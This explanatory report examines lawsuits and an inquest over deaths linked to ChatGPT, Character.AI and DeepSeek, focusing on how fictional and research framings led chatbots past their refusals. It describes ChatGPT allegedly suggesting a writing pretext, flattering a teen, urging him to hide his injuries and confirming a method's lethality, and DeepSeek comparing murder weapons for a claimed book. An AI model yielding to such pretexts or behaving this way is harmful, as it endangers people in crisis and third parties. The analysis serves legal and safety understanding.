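# Fictional and research framings in the 2025 chatbot harm lawsuits

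## The lawsuits and how a chatbot comes to refuse a request

Since October 2024, families have sued the makers of AI chatbots in American courts over the deaths of relatives who had used them. Most of these suits concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, released in November 2022. An earlier group concerns Character.AI, an app where users talk with chatbots that play characters, some invented and some borrowed from television, books or games. Court filings in several cases describe a person in crisis who presented a request as fiction, research or an ordinary task, or who talked with the chatbot inside a continuing story.

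Chatbots refuse some requests, and the reason a user gives can affect whether they do. A novelist and a person in danger may type the same question. The problem common to these cases is how much information a chatbot should give based on a reason it cannot check.

The litigation has grown quickly. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, four of them over suicides. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported eight more complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. A table at the end of this section lists the seven suits most relevant to the rest of this report, each over one death.

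### What a court filing establishes

A civil lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts, names the legal claims those facts would support, and asks for money or a court order. The defendant responds with an answer, which admits some allegations, denies others and adds defences. OpenAI denied the allegations made by the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, and attributed the harm wholly or partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

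Surviving relatives bring a wrongful-death claim to seek compensation for what they have lost, such as the dead person's financial support and companionship. Plaintiffs usually add a survival claim, which the dead person could have brought and a representative now pursues. This is why a parent or spouse in the California cases sues both "individually" and as "successor-in-interest".

Product liability is the other main theory. Under its strict form, a plaintiff must prove that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the company was careless. The ChatGPT plaintiffs allege that the product was dangerously designed and that users were not warned of the danger. They also claim negligence, which does require proof of carelessness. In four of the suits, they also argue negligence per se, under which breaking a statute takes the place of that proof.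 The statute here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that these are old doctrines applied in a new area. Even whether ChatGPT is a "product" is in dispute. In separate litigation over a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a tangible, static product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). If a court accepted that argument, the strict liability claims would fail and the plaintiffs would have to rely on their other claims.

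None of these papers establishes what happened. When a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. A judge or jury makes findings of fact later, after weighing evidence from both sides, and a case that settles usually ends without any. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant in those suits, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of them "in principle", and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

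Lawyers also write filings to win. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the plaintiffs' motion to combine the ChatGPT suits "a partisan presentation". The motion also contains obvious mistakes, such as giving the age of Joshua Enneking, one of the men who died, as 32 on one page and 26 on another. OpenAI's filings call for the same caution, because both sides quote from chat logs that can run to thousands of messages, and each chooses the passages that help its case.

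### What stands between a request and a reply

Several mechanisms determine what a chatbot user sees, and their results can conflict. Suppose a user asks for a one-star review of a restaurant they have never eaten at. The assistant may well decline, because a fake review misleads diners and hurts the owner. The user then says the review is for a short story about a bitter food critic. This is a stated purpose, meaning a reason the user gives for a request, and the assistant usually cannot verify it.

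Developers begin with written rules. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which it has revised several times since May 2024. Such rules often pair a ban with exceptions. A rule book might forbid fake reviews but allow stories about dishonest people. On paper, saying that a fake review is for a story moves the request from the ban to the exception.

Training gives the model a tendency to behave roughly as the rules describe. People or other models use the rules to compare candidate replies, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. Some developers also train their models to reason through the text of the rules before replying. If the training examples contain many genuine requests for stories and few that use a story as a pretext, the words "short story" may by themselves make the model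 more likely to comply, even if the developer never wrote an exception that broad.

The next mechanism is the classifier, a separate model that scores messages for a category of content, such as self-harm or, in the example, fake reviews. The developer picks a threshold and chooses what the system does above it, such as blocking the reply, passing the conversation to a stricter model, alerting a human reviewer or only logging the score. Which text the classifier scores matters a good deal. If it scores the user's message, it may give the story version a lower score, because most messages that mention stories are innocent. If it scores only the finished review, it has no basis for a different score, since the wording of the review could be identical in both cases.

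Companies also add product measures around the model, such as banners with crisis-line numbers, parental controls, age checks and automatic cut-offs. In the restaurant example, the measure might be a notice about the rules of review sites. A classifier's score often triggers such a notice, so a stated purpose that lowers the score can also prevent the notice from appearing. A notice can also appear next to a full reply. A chat log in the lawsuits may therefore contain both harmful content and many referrals to crisis lines, so a party cannot disprove one by pointing to the other.

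The Raine family's complaint is partly about this layer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their allegation that OpenAI could already "identify and stop dangerous conversations", send users to safety resources and flag messages for human review. The family alleges that the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they are right, the problem was that OpenAI had not connected its detection system to these interventions for self-harm, and training the model better would not by itself have fixed that.

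Unlike everything above, terms of use are a contract between company and user, and they do not generate or block text. If the terms permit creative writing but forbid deception, a user may request the story but breaks the terms by later posting the review as genuine. The company can act on a breach afterwards by closing the account or, as OpenAI has done in *Raine*, by citing the breach in its defence.

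The example also shows that a stated purpose doesn't limit how the text can be used, since a complete, convincing review written for the story would work just as well on a real review site. A scene in which the critic types in a fury and regrets it by morning might not need a usable review. Information specific enough to help someone carry out an act, as distinct from a depiction or discussion of the act, is usually called operational detail. A writer can honestly want help with fiction and still ask for more operational detail than the story needs.

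### Framing-based exceptions

A framing-based exception is a rule or learned habit that leads an assistant to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, because the user presents it as fiction, research or another accepted purpose. A fictional framing presents the request as material for a story, a character or an invented world. A research framing presents it as study, a school assignment, journalism or professional inquiry.

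Developers have good reason to allow such exceptions. Crime novelists, nursing students and reporters all ask about grim subjects, and refusing all of them would be over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless or legitimate requests. The exceptions become a problem with at-risk users, people who are suicidal or in another acute crisis while using the chatbot, whether or not the system recognises it. Their messages, images or chat history may contain a risk signal, meaning anything that suggests danger. A framing-based exception can then favour a full reply even though the risk signal is a reason against giving one.

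A fictional or other purpose can enter a conversation in three ways, and the lawsuits are hard to compare without keeping them apart.

- *The user gives the purpose.* The user says, unprompted, that the restaurant review is for a story. The assistant has a claim to weigh, and the claim may be true or false.
- *The assistant suggests the purpose.* The user asks for a fake review and gives no reason. The assistant declines, but adds that it could help if the review were for a story, and the user says that it is. The user's statement now tells the assistant very little, because the assistant has just explained which statement would work.
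- *Role-play is the setting.* The chatbot has been speaking as a food critic for weeks, and the review comes up as one more turn in the conversation. Nobody offers a reason for the request, so there is no claim to check.

Each needs a different fix. When a user gives a doubtful purpose, a developer could make the assistant more sceptical or limit the operational detail it provides for any purpose. To stop the assistant from suggesting purposes itself, the developer would have to change how the assistant words its refusals. Scepticism about stated reasons doesn't help in a role-play, where it is hard to tell whether a despairing line expresses the user's own feelings or those of the character the user is playing.

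The three can also overlap. A user may adopt a purpose the assistant suggested and repeat it unprompted a week later. A log excerpt that begins in the second week would then make the purpose look like the user's own idea.

### The cases

The two Character.AI suits were filed in federal courts. Megan Garcia filed the first in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The suit over the death of Juliana Peralta was one of three complaints filed in mid-September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) lists the District of Colorado among the courts.

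The five OpenAI suits began in California state courts. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate them with seven others. Coordination puts related suits before one judge for shared rulings and exchange of evidence, but each remains a separate suit. OpenAI supported the petition and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The judge also stayed (paused) the cases until a trial judge could take over. The ages, filing dates and courts for these five come from the memorandum plaintiffs' lawyers filed to support the petition.

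| Case | Age | Filed | Court | Framing alleged | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Character.AI) | 14 | October 2024 | US District Court, Middle District of Florida | Role-play as the setting | Closed: dismissal in January 2026 after a reported settlement |
| Peralta (Character.AI) | 13 | September 2025 | US District Court, District of Colorado | Role-play as the setting | Settlement reported in January 2026 |
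| Raine (OpenAI) | 16 | 26 August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Fictional framing | Pending, coordinated |
| Shamblin (OpenAI) | 23 | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Not stated in the lawyers' summary | Pending, coordinated |
| Lacey (OpenAI) | 17 | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Not stated in the lawyers' summary | Pending, coordinated |
| Enneking (OpenAI) | 26 (32 in one passage) | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Not stated in the lawyers' summary | Pending, coordinated |
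| Ceccanti (OpenAI; the case name is *Fox*) | 48 | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Not stated in the lawyers' summary | Pending, coordinated |

"Not stated" means only that the lawyers' summary mentions no framing. The summaries run to a few lines each and describe kinds of harm, not particular exchanges, so a full complaint may well allege a framing that its summary leaves out. In the memorandum, the plaintiffs list what they think their cases have in common: ChatGPT's lasting memory of personal details, human-like manner, sycophancy (a habit of agreeing with and flattering the user), pressure to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. The list does not include framing-based exceptions. Framings appear in the facts of individual cases, and the plaintiffs are not always the ones who raise them. In *Raine*, OpenAI itself contends that the teenager passed off requests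 as being for a character.

The Character.AI entries are based on reports from January 2026. According to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026), Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's suit after the parties told her they had settled, and they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* includes the Peralta case in its account of the settlements. Tech Justice Law, one of the firms behind the Garcia suit, still lists it as "Active", but that entry dates from 18 February, within the 90 days.

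The OpenAI suits remain open. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, dated 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. More cases are due to join the coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law announced three in October 2026, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The table omits these three because the lawyers' announcement describes philosophical conversations and delusions but does not mention a fictional or research purpose.

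## Adam Raine and the claim to be writing a story

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father found the conversations on his phone, and the family sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed in October, recounts the conversations at length. The family's lawyers chose every excerpt in it. Adam claims to be writing a story in only one of the exchanges they quote.

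### From schoolwork to the final conversation

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late November he was writing to it about feeling numb and seeing no meaning in life. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) describes the early replies as supportive and hopeful. His parents stress that ChatGPT did not suggest talking to a mental health professional when he first described these feelings. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. Adam presented all of this as his own experience, not as fiction.

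From January 2025, Adam Raine asked ChatGPT about suicide methods. His parents say that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources, and that he then asked for more. They mention no fictional purpose for these requests, but they summarise most of the requests instead of quoting them, so a summary could have left out such a purpose.

On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, meaning persistent thoughts of suicide, and called it "active" after he mentioned steps he had taken. In other messages he said he would kill himself that night. According to his parents, ChatGPT gently suggested reaching out for help each time and then continued the conversation.

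The exchange about a character dates from about 21 March. Early on 22 March, after a first suicide attempt, Raine wrote to ChatGPT again. He told it about three more attempts, on 24 March, 27 March and 4 April, and twice sent photographs of his injuries. He did not attribute any of this to a character.

In this period, ChatGPT once gave Raine first-aid advice and once warned him that his life could be in danger. But it also told him how to hide an injury and called it "wise" to avoid opening up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans for his family to find so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to.

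Fiction came up again on 6 April, but only as a figure of speech. Raine described a plan for his own death, and ChatGPT compared it to the way someone might plan the ending of a story. The next day, ChatGPT referred to his death as "already written". ChatGPT introduced the literary language both times, and Raine had not asked it to treat the plan as fiction.

In the early hours of 10 April he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and ChatGPT offered to help him write them a letter. (The complaint gives that date in one paragraph and "five days before his death" in another.) That night, his parents allege, ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from their cabinet without waking them. At 4:33 a.m. on 11 April he sent a photograph of what he had prepared and asked whether it could kill a person. ChatGPT gave a technical assessment that it could, and added that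 they could talk about whatever was behind the question. He then said plainly what he had prepared it for. ChatGPT replied, in part, "I know what you're asking" and confirmed the assessment.

### Who introduced the fictional purpose

The parents and The New York Times both say that ChatGPT gave Adam the idea of claiming to write fiction, but the newspaper is not an independent source for this. In the passage the parents quote, Adam asked a general question about one method without giving a reason, and ChatGPT answered in detail. It then invited him to say if he was asking from a "writing or world-building angle", in which case it could help with accuracy and realism. If he was asking "for personal reasons", it was "here for that too". The parents argue that this taught him how to get round the safeguards.

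The Times report also says, without attributing the claim to anyone, that Adam learned to bypass the safeguards by saying his requests were for a story, "an idea ChatGPT gave him". The family declined to share the full transcript with the newspaper, and the report notes that the examples it quotes were in Raine and Raine's original *Complaint* (2025). The newspaper interviewed the parents, who had read the logs, but it had no separate copy of the conversations to check their memories or their lawyers' excerpts against.

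The phrase "building a character" appears in the *First Amended Complaint* as Adam's own words, but the Times report does not quote it. Right after the offer about writing, he asked a more specific question. ChatGPT resisted and gave crisis resources. He answered "No" and said he was building a character. ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave a full answer "for a character". The parents say this answer listed materials and steps.

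The lawyers replace the text of ChatGPT's resistance with a short note in square brackets. The missing text could show whether ChatGPT repeated its offer about writing just before Raine accepted it. His "No" suggests he was responding to a question or an assumption about his safety, but that is a guess from one word.

Unlike the assistant in the restaurant-review example, ChatGPT had already answered when it named an acceptable reason, which it did while offering more help. Adam gave a similar reason as soon as he met resistance, so his claim to be writing a story is poor evidence that he really was. The quoted part of ChatGPT's reply contains no question about the story, such as who the character was or what the scene needed.

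How often he made such claims is unclear. The Times report refers to "requests" in the plural. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary written before OpenAI had responded to the suit, concludes from the complaint that he "routinely jailbroke" the model, meaning he regularly used a trick to get past its restrictions. The amended complaint quotes one such claim. The lawyers had a reason to leave out any others, since repeated pretexts would help OpenAI argue that he misused the product, and they may have done so. Early readers may also have inferred a habit from a single exchange.

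### How much the claim explains

The March exchange is fairly good evidence that the claim changed ChatGPT's answer. Raine asked a question and met resistance, then added a purpose and got a full reply. Little else seems to have changed between the two replies. But this is a single case, and chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Contradicting ChatGPT might also have been enough without the claim, since he was using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI later admitted had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive".

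ChatGPT had also received many risk signals by then. The parents say that it had the "full history" of his suicidal thoughts when it answered him in March. This is uncertain because a chatbot works from the text the system supplies with each message, usually the current conversation and any notes saved from earlier ones. GPT-4o's memory feature saved such notes, and the parents allege that they recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The parents do not show whether the text the model received on 21 March also included his statements of 10 March. If it did, an unverified claim about a character outweighed an explicit account of suicidal thoughts and preparations. Otherwise, the failure lay partly in what the system passed to the model.

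The claim to be writing a story explains much less of the other exchanges. ChatGPT had answered the general question in March before either it or Adam mentioned writing. His parents describe detailed answers about several methods from January onwards and mention no pretext. In the final exchange, Adam gave no purpose at first and then stated the real one, and ChatGPT still confirmed its assessment. A rule that ChatGPT ignore all claims to be writing fiction would not have changed that exchange.

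In both the March and April conversations, ChatGPT gave a technical answer before raising the question of Raine's reasons, so nothing he then said about his purpose could affect that answer.

The claim to be writing a story could still have had an effect in April, when Adam Raine no longer needed a pretext. His parents allege that he died by a method ChatGPT had explained to him. The answer "for a character" concerned the same method, so some of what he knew may have come from it. But they also allege that ChatGPT taught him about this method over multiple conversations, and the complaint doesn't show how much that one answer added.

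Other explanations fit the unframed exchanges better. The parents put most weight on OpenAI's alleged weakening of its written rules on self-harm, which would have affected replies with or without a story. An OpenAI safety employee told The New York Times about a related choice. An earlier version of the chatbot gave a crisis line and did not otherwise engage. Users found the cut-off jarring, and experts advised that continued dialogue might support people better, so the company trained ChatGPT to share resources and keep talking. That policy is defensible for someone who wants to be heard, but Adam's parents say ChatGPT kept talking to him and also answering his questions about methods.

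OpenAI pointed to conversation length, telling the newspaper that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The parents cite a test result that seems to support this, from the safety document OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. By their reading, GPT-4o's success rate on requests for self-harm instructions was 100% when testers asked a single question and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. They still call OpenAI's explanation a distraction because, they say, the logs often contain no warning even in a first exchange.

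The parents are asking the court to order OpenAI to refuse requests for suicide methods, with safeguards that users cannot circumvent, and to end conversations automatically when such methods come up. Both measures would apply whether or not a user mentioned a story, and novelists would have more legitimate requests refused.

### What the flagging figures measure

The parents also argue that OpenAI's own systems had detected the danger. They rely partly on scores from the company's Moderation API, a classifier that covers images as well as text. The *First Amended Complaint* gives these figures for the whole period:

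| What the parents counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Adam's messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 to 3 in December 2024, over 20 by April 2025 |
| Self-harm score for his final photograph | 0% |

A score of 90% means that the classifier rated a message as very likely to belong in the self-harm category, not that the writer had a 90% chance of coming to harm. More than half of the flagged messages (196) scored 50% or less, so a company worried about false alarms could reasonably have ignored many of them individually. It would be harder to justify ignoring 23 messages above 90% from one account, or a rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20. The parents say no safeguard ever ended a conversation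 or notified them.

Adam's parents present the moderation scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems registered at the time, but they do not explain how their lawyers obtained them. OpenAI offers the Moderation API to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's saved messages through it after his death. The scores would then show what the classifier could detect, but would not prove that OpenAI received a warning while he was alive. This could matter a great deal at trial, because the parents accuse the company of knowing about the crisis and doing nothing.

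The parents give no score for the message about building a character. A low score would suggest that the fictional purpose had misled the classifier as well as the chatbot. The 0% score for the final photograph is a different kind of failure, because Adam had attached no story to it. ChatGPT's reply to the same photograph discussed whether what it showed could kill a person. The classifier may have scored the image alone, without the conversation that was available to ChatGPT.

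ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, a sixfold difference that his parents cite as evidence against OpenAI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because ChatGPT's quoted replies are mostly much longer than Adam's messages. Some of ChatGPT's mentions were also probably attempts to get him help, since a reply that named a suicide hotline would presumably add to its total.

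*News Alert* (2025), a press notice about the amended complaint, puts the share of Adam's chats that contained self-harm language at 1.6% in January, 11% in March and 17% in April. The complaint mentions only a "tenfold increase". According to the notice, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day to 300 over the same months.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the classifier's. Seventeen per cent of 300 is 51 chats a day, and eight days at that rate would exceed the 377 messages flagged over the whole period. The notice's figures may be based on particular words, which would catch far more messages than the classifier flagged. Or 300 may have been a peak. One paragraph of the complaint gives it as a daily level by April, and another as the number he sent "in a single day". Either way, he was writing about self-harm much more often by April. His condition was getting worse over those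 months, so the rise alone does not show what ChatGPT contributed.

### OpenAI's account and the sealed logs

Raine and Raine (2025) told a Senate hearing in September that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching" Adam "towards suicide". In its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but argued that his full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

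Evidence from the family supports both factual points. Adam's father told The New York Times that he repeatedly saw helpline messages in the chats, particularly where his son had asked about methods. In one message the parents quote, Adam says he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

Neither point shows what ChatGPT contributed. A long history of suicidal thoughts could mean Raine would have been in danger anyway, but it is also a reason to take more care with a user who discloses it. Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told the newspaper that people have many reasons for considering suicide and that "it's rarely one thing".

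The number of referrals also doesn't show what came after each one, which a court would need to know to judge them. In March, ChatGPT resisted Adam's question and gave him crisis resources, a reply that would presumably count towards the 100, but one message later it gave him the detailed answer.

MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarises another argument OpenAI makes from the logs. The company says that in the days and weeks before he died, Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If so, he had not turned only to ChatGPT. The parents' excerpts include at least one such attempt, in which he tried to get his mother to notice an injury without telling her about it. By his account, she said nothing, and ChatGPT replied that it saw him even if she did not. The parents use that exchange to show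 that ChatGPT was taking his family's place, but OpenAI could use it to show that he sought help elsewhere.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, acknowledged to employees in August 2025 that some of ChatGPT's responses in the days before Adam's death showed where safeguards "did not work as intended", according to the Times report. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of the company to shift liability (Tuquero, 2025). He pointed to the instructions ChatGPT gave and its messages on Adam's last night.

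OpenAI also objects that the parents quote selectively. It told Tuquero that their excerpts "require more context" and that it had submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot read them. In its general statement on these lawsuits, the company says they involve private information that needs sensitive handling in a public court.

Some of the gaps are visible in the complaint. ChatGPT's reply telling Adam that it knew him better than his brother did was 384 words long, according to Tuquero, and the parents quote about 40 of them. They quote ChatGPT's last message several times, but only one of those quotations includes its request that he talk "before you lean into anything final". In his message after the first attempt, Adam refers to something ChatGPT had already told him about it, but the complaint does not reproduce that reply. The sealed transcripts should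 contain it, and whatever ChatGPT wrote in March before Adam said he was building a character.

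## Requests explained as research or a practical task

People can also explain a dangerous question as research, curiosity, worry about a friend or a household job. A chatbot cannot check these reasons, just as it could not check Adam Raine's claim about a character. There is little evidence that such explanations contributed to a death. The clearest account of a research framing comes from an English inquest rather than an American lawsuit. The lawyers' court summaries mention no stated purpose for requests by Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Zane Shamblin or Joe Ceccanti, whose families sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025.

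### The four death suits of November 2025

A practical purpose would matter most in the Lacey case, because the central allegation concerns instructions. Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, died by suicide on 2 June 2025. Fortune reported that, according to the lawsuit, he had begun using ChatGPT for help. The family's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that the chatbot fostered an intense relationship with him, that he withdrew from other people and activities, and that after some weeks ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions for suicide.

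The lawyers mention no harmless practical use in that summary, but they also leave out what Amaurie wrote and whether ChatGPT answered right away. He may have given an ordinary reason for his question, and only the full complaint or the chat log could show whether he did.

Briefly's *The Fight to Hold AI Companies Accountable for Children's Deaths*, a summary of a WIRED article, quotes Amaurie's father, Cedric Lacey, as saying that his son "was talking about killing himself" in the messages where ChatGPT gave the instructions. Lacey had thought Amaurie was using the chatbot for schoolwork. If his description of the messages is accurate, they contained an explicit sign of risk, and the mention of an everyday task should not have outweighed it.

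The lawyers describe open encouragement in two of the other cases. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, they allege that ChatGPT manipulated Joshua Enneking over months and coached him through a suicide plan. They also allege that Zane Shamblin received encouragement and then detailed instructions up to the moment of his death.

At least one user in these lawsuits seems to have been open about his intentions. Tech Justice Law's list of press coverage includes a USA Today article headlined "He Told ChatGPT He Was Suicidal." If a user can say that and still get help with a plan, he doesn't need to present his request as research or a practical task.

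Matthew Bergman, whose firm helped bring the suits, said in a Tech Justice Law press release that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to emotionally entangle users". A pretext adds nothing to that theory and could support OpenAI's misuse defence, which may be another reason the complaints don't mention users' stated purposes. Raine's parents had a particular reason to quote a pretext anyway, since they say ChatGPT suggested it.

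### Later lawsuits

Research framings are just as hard to find in later suits. Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. In the opening of Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), her lawyers describe Alice as openly distressed and mention no stated purpose for her requests. The headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) is consistent with that description.

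Mathias Habib's philosophical conversations with ChatGPT come closer to intellectual inquiry, but his family's lawyers allege that the chatbot led him into them "unprompted" (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If so, the boy gave no reason for the conversations that ChatGPT could have evaluated.

Research framings look rare in the pleadings, but the number of complaints that mention them would be a poor measure of how often people use them, because lawyers reuse text. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight suits that state attorneys general filed in October 2026.

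### The inquest into Luca Walker's death

Luca Walker, a teenager, died in May 2025, and Winchester Coroner's Court in southern England recorded his death as suicide. This was an inquest rather than a lawsuit, and nobody was claiming money from OpenAI. The coroner has to establish who died, and when, where and how, and may not decide who is legally liable.

The best public source is an extract from a Guardian report of 31 March 2026, which the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) reproduced. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that from what he had read, Walker, the teenager, was "asking for specifics". He said ChatGPT did seem to apply "an element of worry" about why, but this did not stop the conversation. According to Wilkinson, Walker got past it by saying he was asking for research, not for himself.

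Particle's *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* attributes a similar account to a police witness, though it is an automated news summary and so a weaker source. Detective Sergeant Garry Knight reportedly told the court that stating a research purpose could bypass the chatbot's prompt to seek help, and that ChatGPT then set out effective methods. Police used digital forensics to establish what Walker asked shortly after midnight.

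This is better evidence than an allegation in a complaint, because neither the officer nor the coroner stood to gain from blaming OpenAI. But it is much less detailed than the Raine complaint. Only a few sentences of summary are public, with no transcript, so the order of events is partly guesswork. Wilkinson's remark about ChatGPT's "worry" suggests that ChatGPT raised the question of Walker's reasons before he gave any. If it asked directly whether he was in danger, he may have given the answer that would let the conversation continue.

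According to the coroner, Walker denied that the question was about himself and said it was for research. Raine's reply in March also began with a denial, "No," and then mentioned the character. Either the denial or the explanation could have changed ChatGPT's answer, and the coroner's summary doesn't separate their effects. A developer would need to know which it was, because training a model not to accept research claims at face value would achieve little if the model still becomes less cautious whenever a user denies being at risk.

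Walker's parents told the court they had not known he was struggling, according to Particle. His conversation with ChatGPT may have been one of the few chances for anyone to notice. Wilkinson said he was concerned about the impact of AI software but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. His reluctance is striking because English coroners can write to an organisation and urge it to prevent future deaths, but he may have doubted that a letter about one death could deal with a technology changing this fast.

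### The Prestatyn killing

Tristan Roberts, 18, reportedly had a similar exchange with a chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek before he killed his mother, Angela Shellis, in Prestatyn, Wales, in the early hours of 24 October 2025. According to a WalesOnline court report that Update Gamers reproduced, he asked the chatbot which of two weapons was better for a murder, and it refused to answer. When he said he was writing a book on serial killers and asked again, it compared the two weapons and suggested which would suit an inexperienced killer.

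This account comes from press reports of what a barrister told the court. The British broadcaster LBC (2026) also named DeepSeek in its coverage of the sentencing. The official documents do not mention a chatbot. In *Rex -v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks*, the judge, Rowlands (2026), referred to weeks of planning and several hours of internet research. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* (2026) likewise describes research into methods of killing without naming the tools Roberts used. Roberts pleaded guilty, so no jury had to examine the exchange.

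If the press account is right, the pattern closely matches the Raine and Walker cases. The chatbot resisted, the user gave a purpose, and the chatbot then answered nearly the same question. DeepSeek's involvement also suggests that the weakness is not limited to OpenAI's models.

The answer also went further than the purpose required. "A book on serial killers" could mean a novel or a work of true crime. A true-crime writer needs to know what real killers did and a novelist needs a believable scene, but neither has much use for advice suited to a beginner.

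The comparison has limits because the person in danger in Prestatyn was Shellis, who had no part in the conversation. A helpline number or a reply that keeps the user talking may help someone who is suicidal, but neither would have done much for Shellis.

The warning signs also appeared in different places. Raine described his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. Roberts posted on Discord about killing his mother, and the judge said relatives feared for her safety. Nothing in the public accounts suggests DeepSeek had access to any of this. But his first question to DeepSeek was explicitly about murder, and his claim to be writing a book was not a good reason to disregard it.

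Responsibility is also simpler in the murder case. Rowlands sentenced Roberts to life imprisonment, with a minimum term of 22 years and six months, for what Roberts planned and did. He did not have to decide whether DeepSeek's answer influenced the choice of weapon. In the suits over suicides, the chatbot's contribution to the death is one of the main disputes.

### What each purpose would justify if true

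Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, argues that an alarming question can have an innocent explanation even when the user offers none. The article discusses a lawsuit over the April 2025 attack, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" after the gunman asked about guns, busy times on campus and which mass shootings attract attention.

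Brown replies that someone might ask such things out of curiosity, for hunting or self-protection, or for academic research, media criticism or violence prevention. She adds that he may have asked them in separate sessions. Her point is fair for each question alone but weaker for the three together, because few of her reasons would explain them all. Hunting, for example, would explain a question about how a gun works but not one about which shootings make the news.

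Her list shows why it helps to treat purposes separately. Even if an assistant completely believes a user's stated reason, that reason justifies only what an honest person would need for it. The table applies this to questions about suicide or other dangerous subjects.

| Stated purpose | What an honest user would need | What the purpose would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Rates, causes, history, evidence on prevention | Step-by-step instructions, or advice fitted to one person |
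| Curiosity | A general explanation | Exact details needed to carry out the act |
| Concern for a friend | Warning signs, how to raise the subject, whom to call | How the friend could carry out a plan |
| A practical task | Working instructions for that task | Details with no bearing on the task |

Requests explained as research cover the widest range of needs. Most students and journalists could do their work with the material in the second column. Some specialists need more, such as those who compare the lethality of different methods to work out which restrictions would save lives. They can usually get that from published data, so a chatbot's refusal slows them down somewhat. According to the coroner, Walker gave "research" as his only explanation and asked for specifics. Believing him would not have justified telling him which methods were most effective.

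Curiosity is probably the most common honest reason for these requests, but it is the weakest justification for giving detail, because a curious person loses little by getting a general answer.

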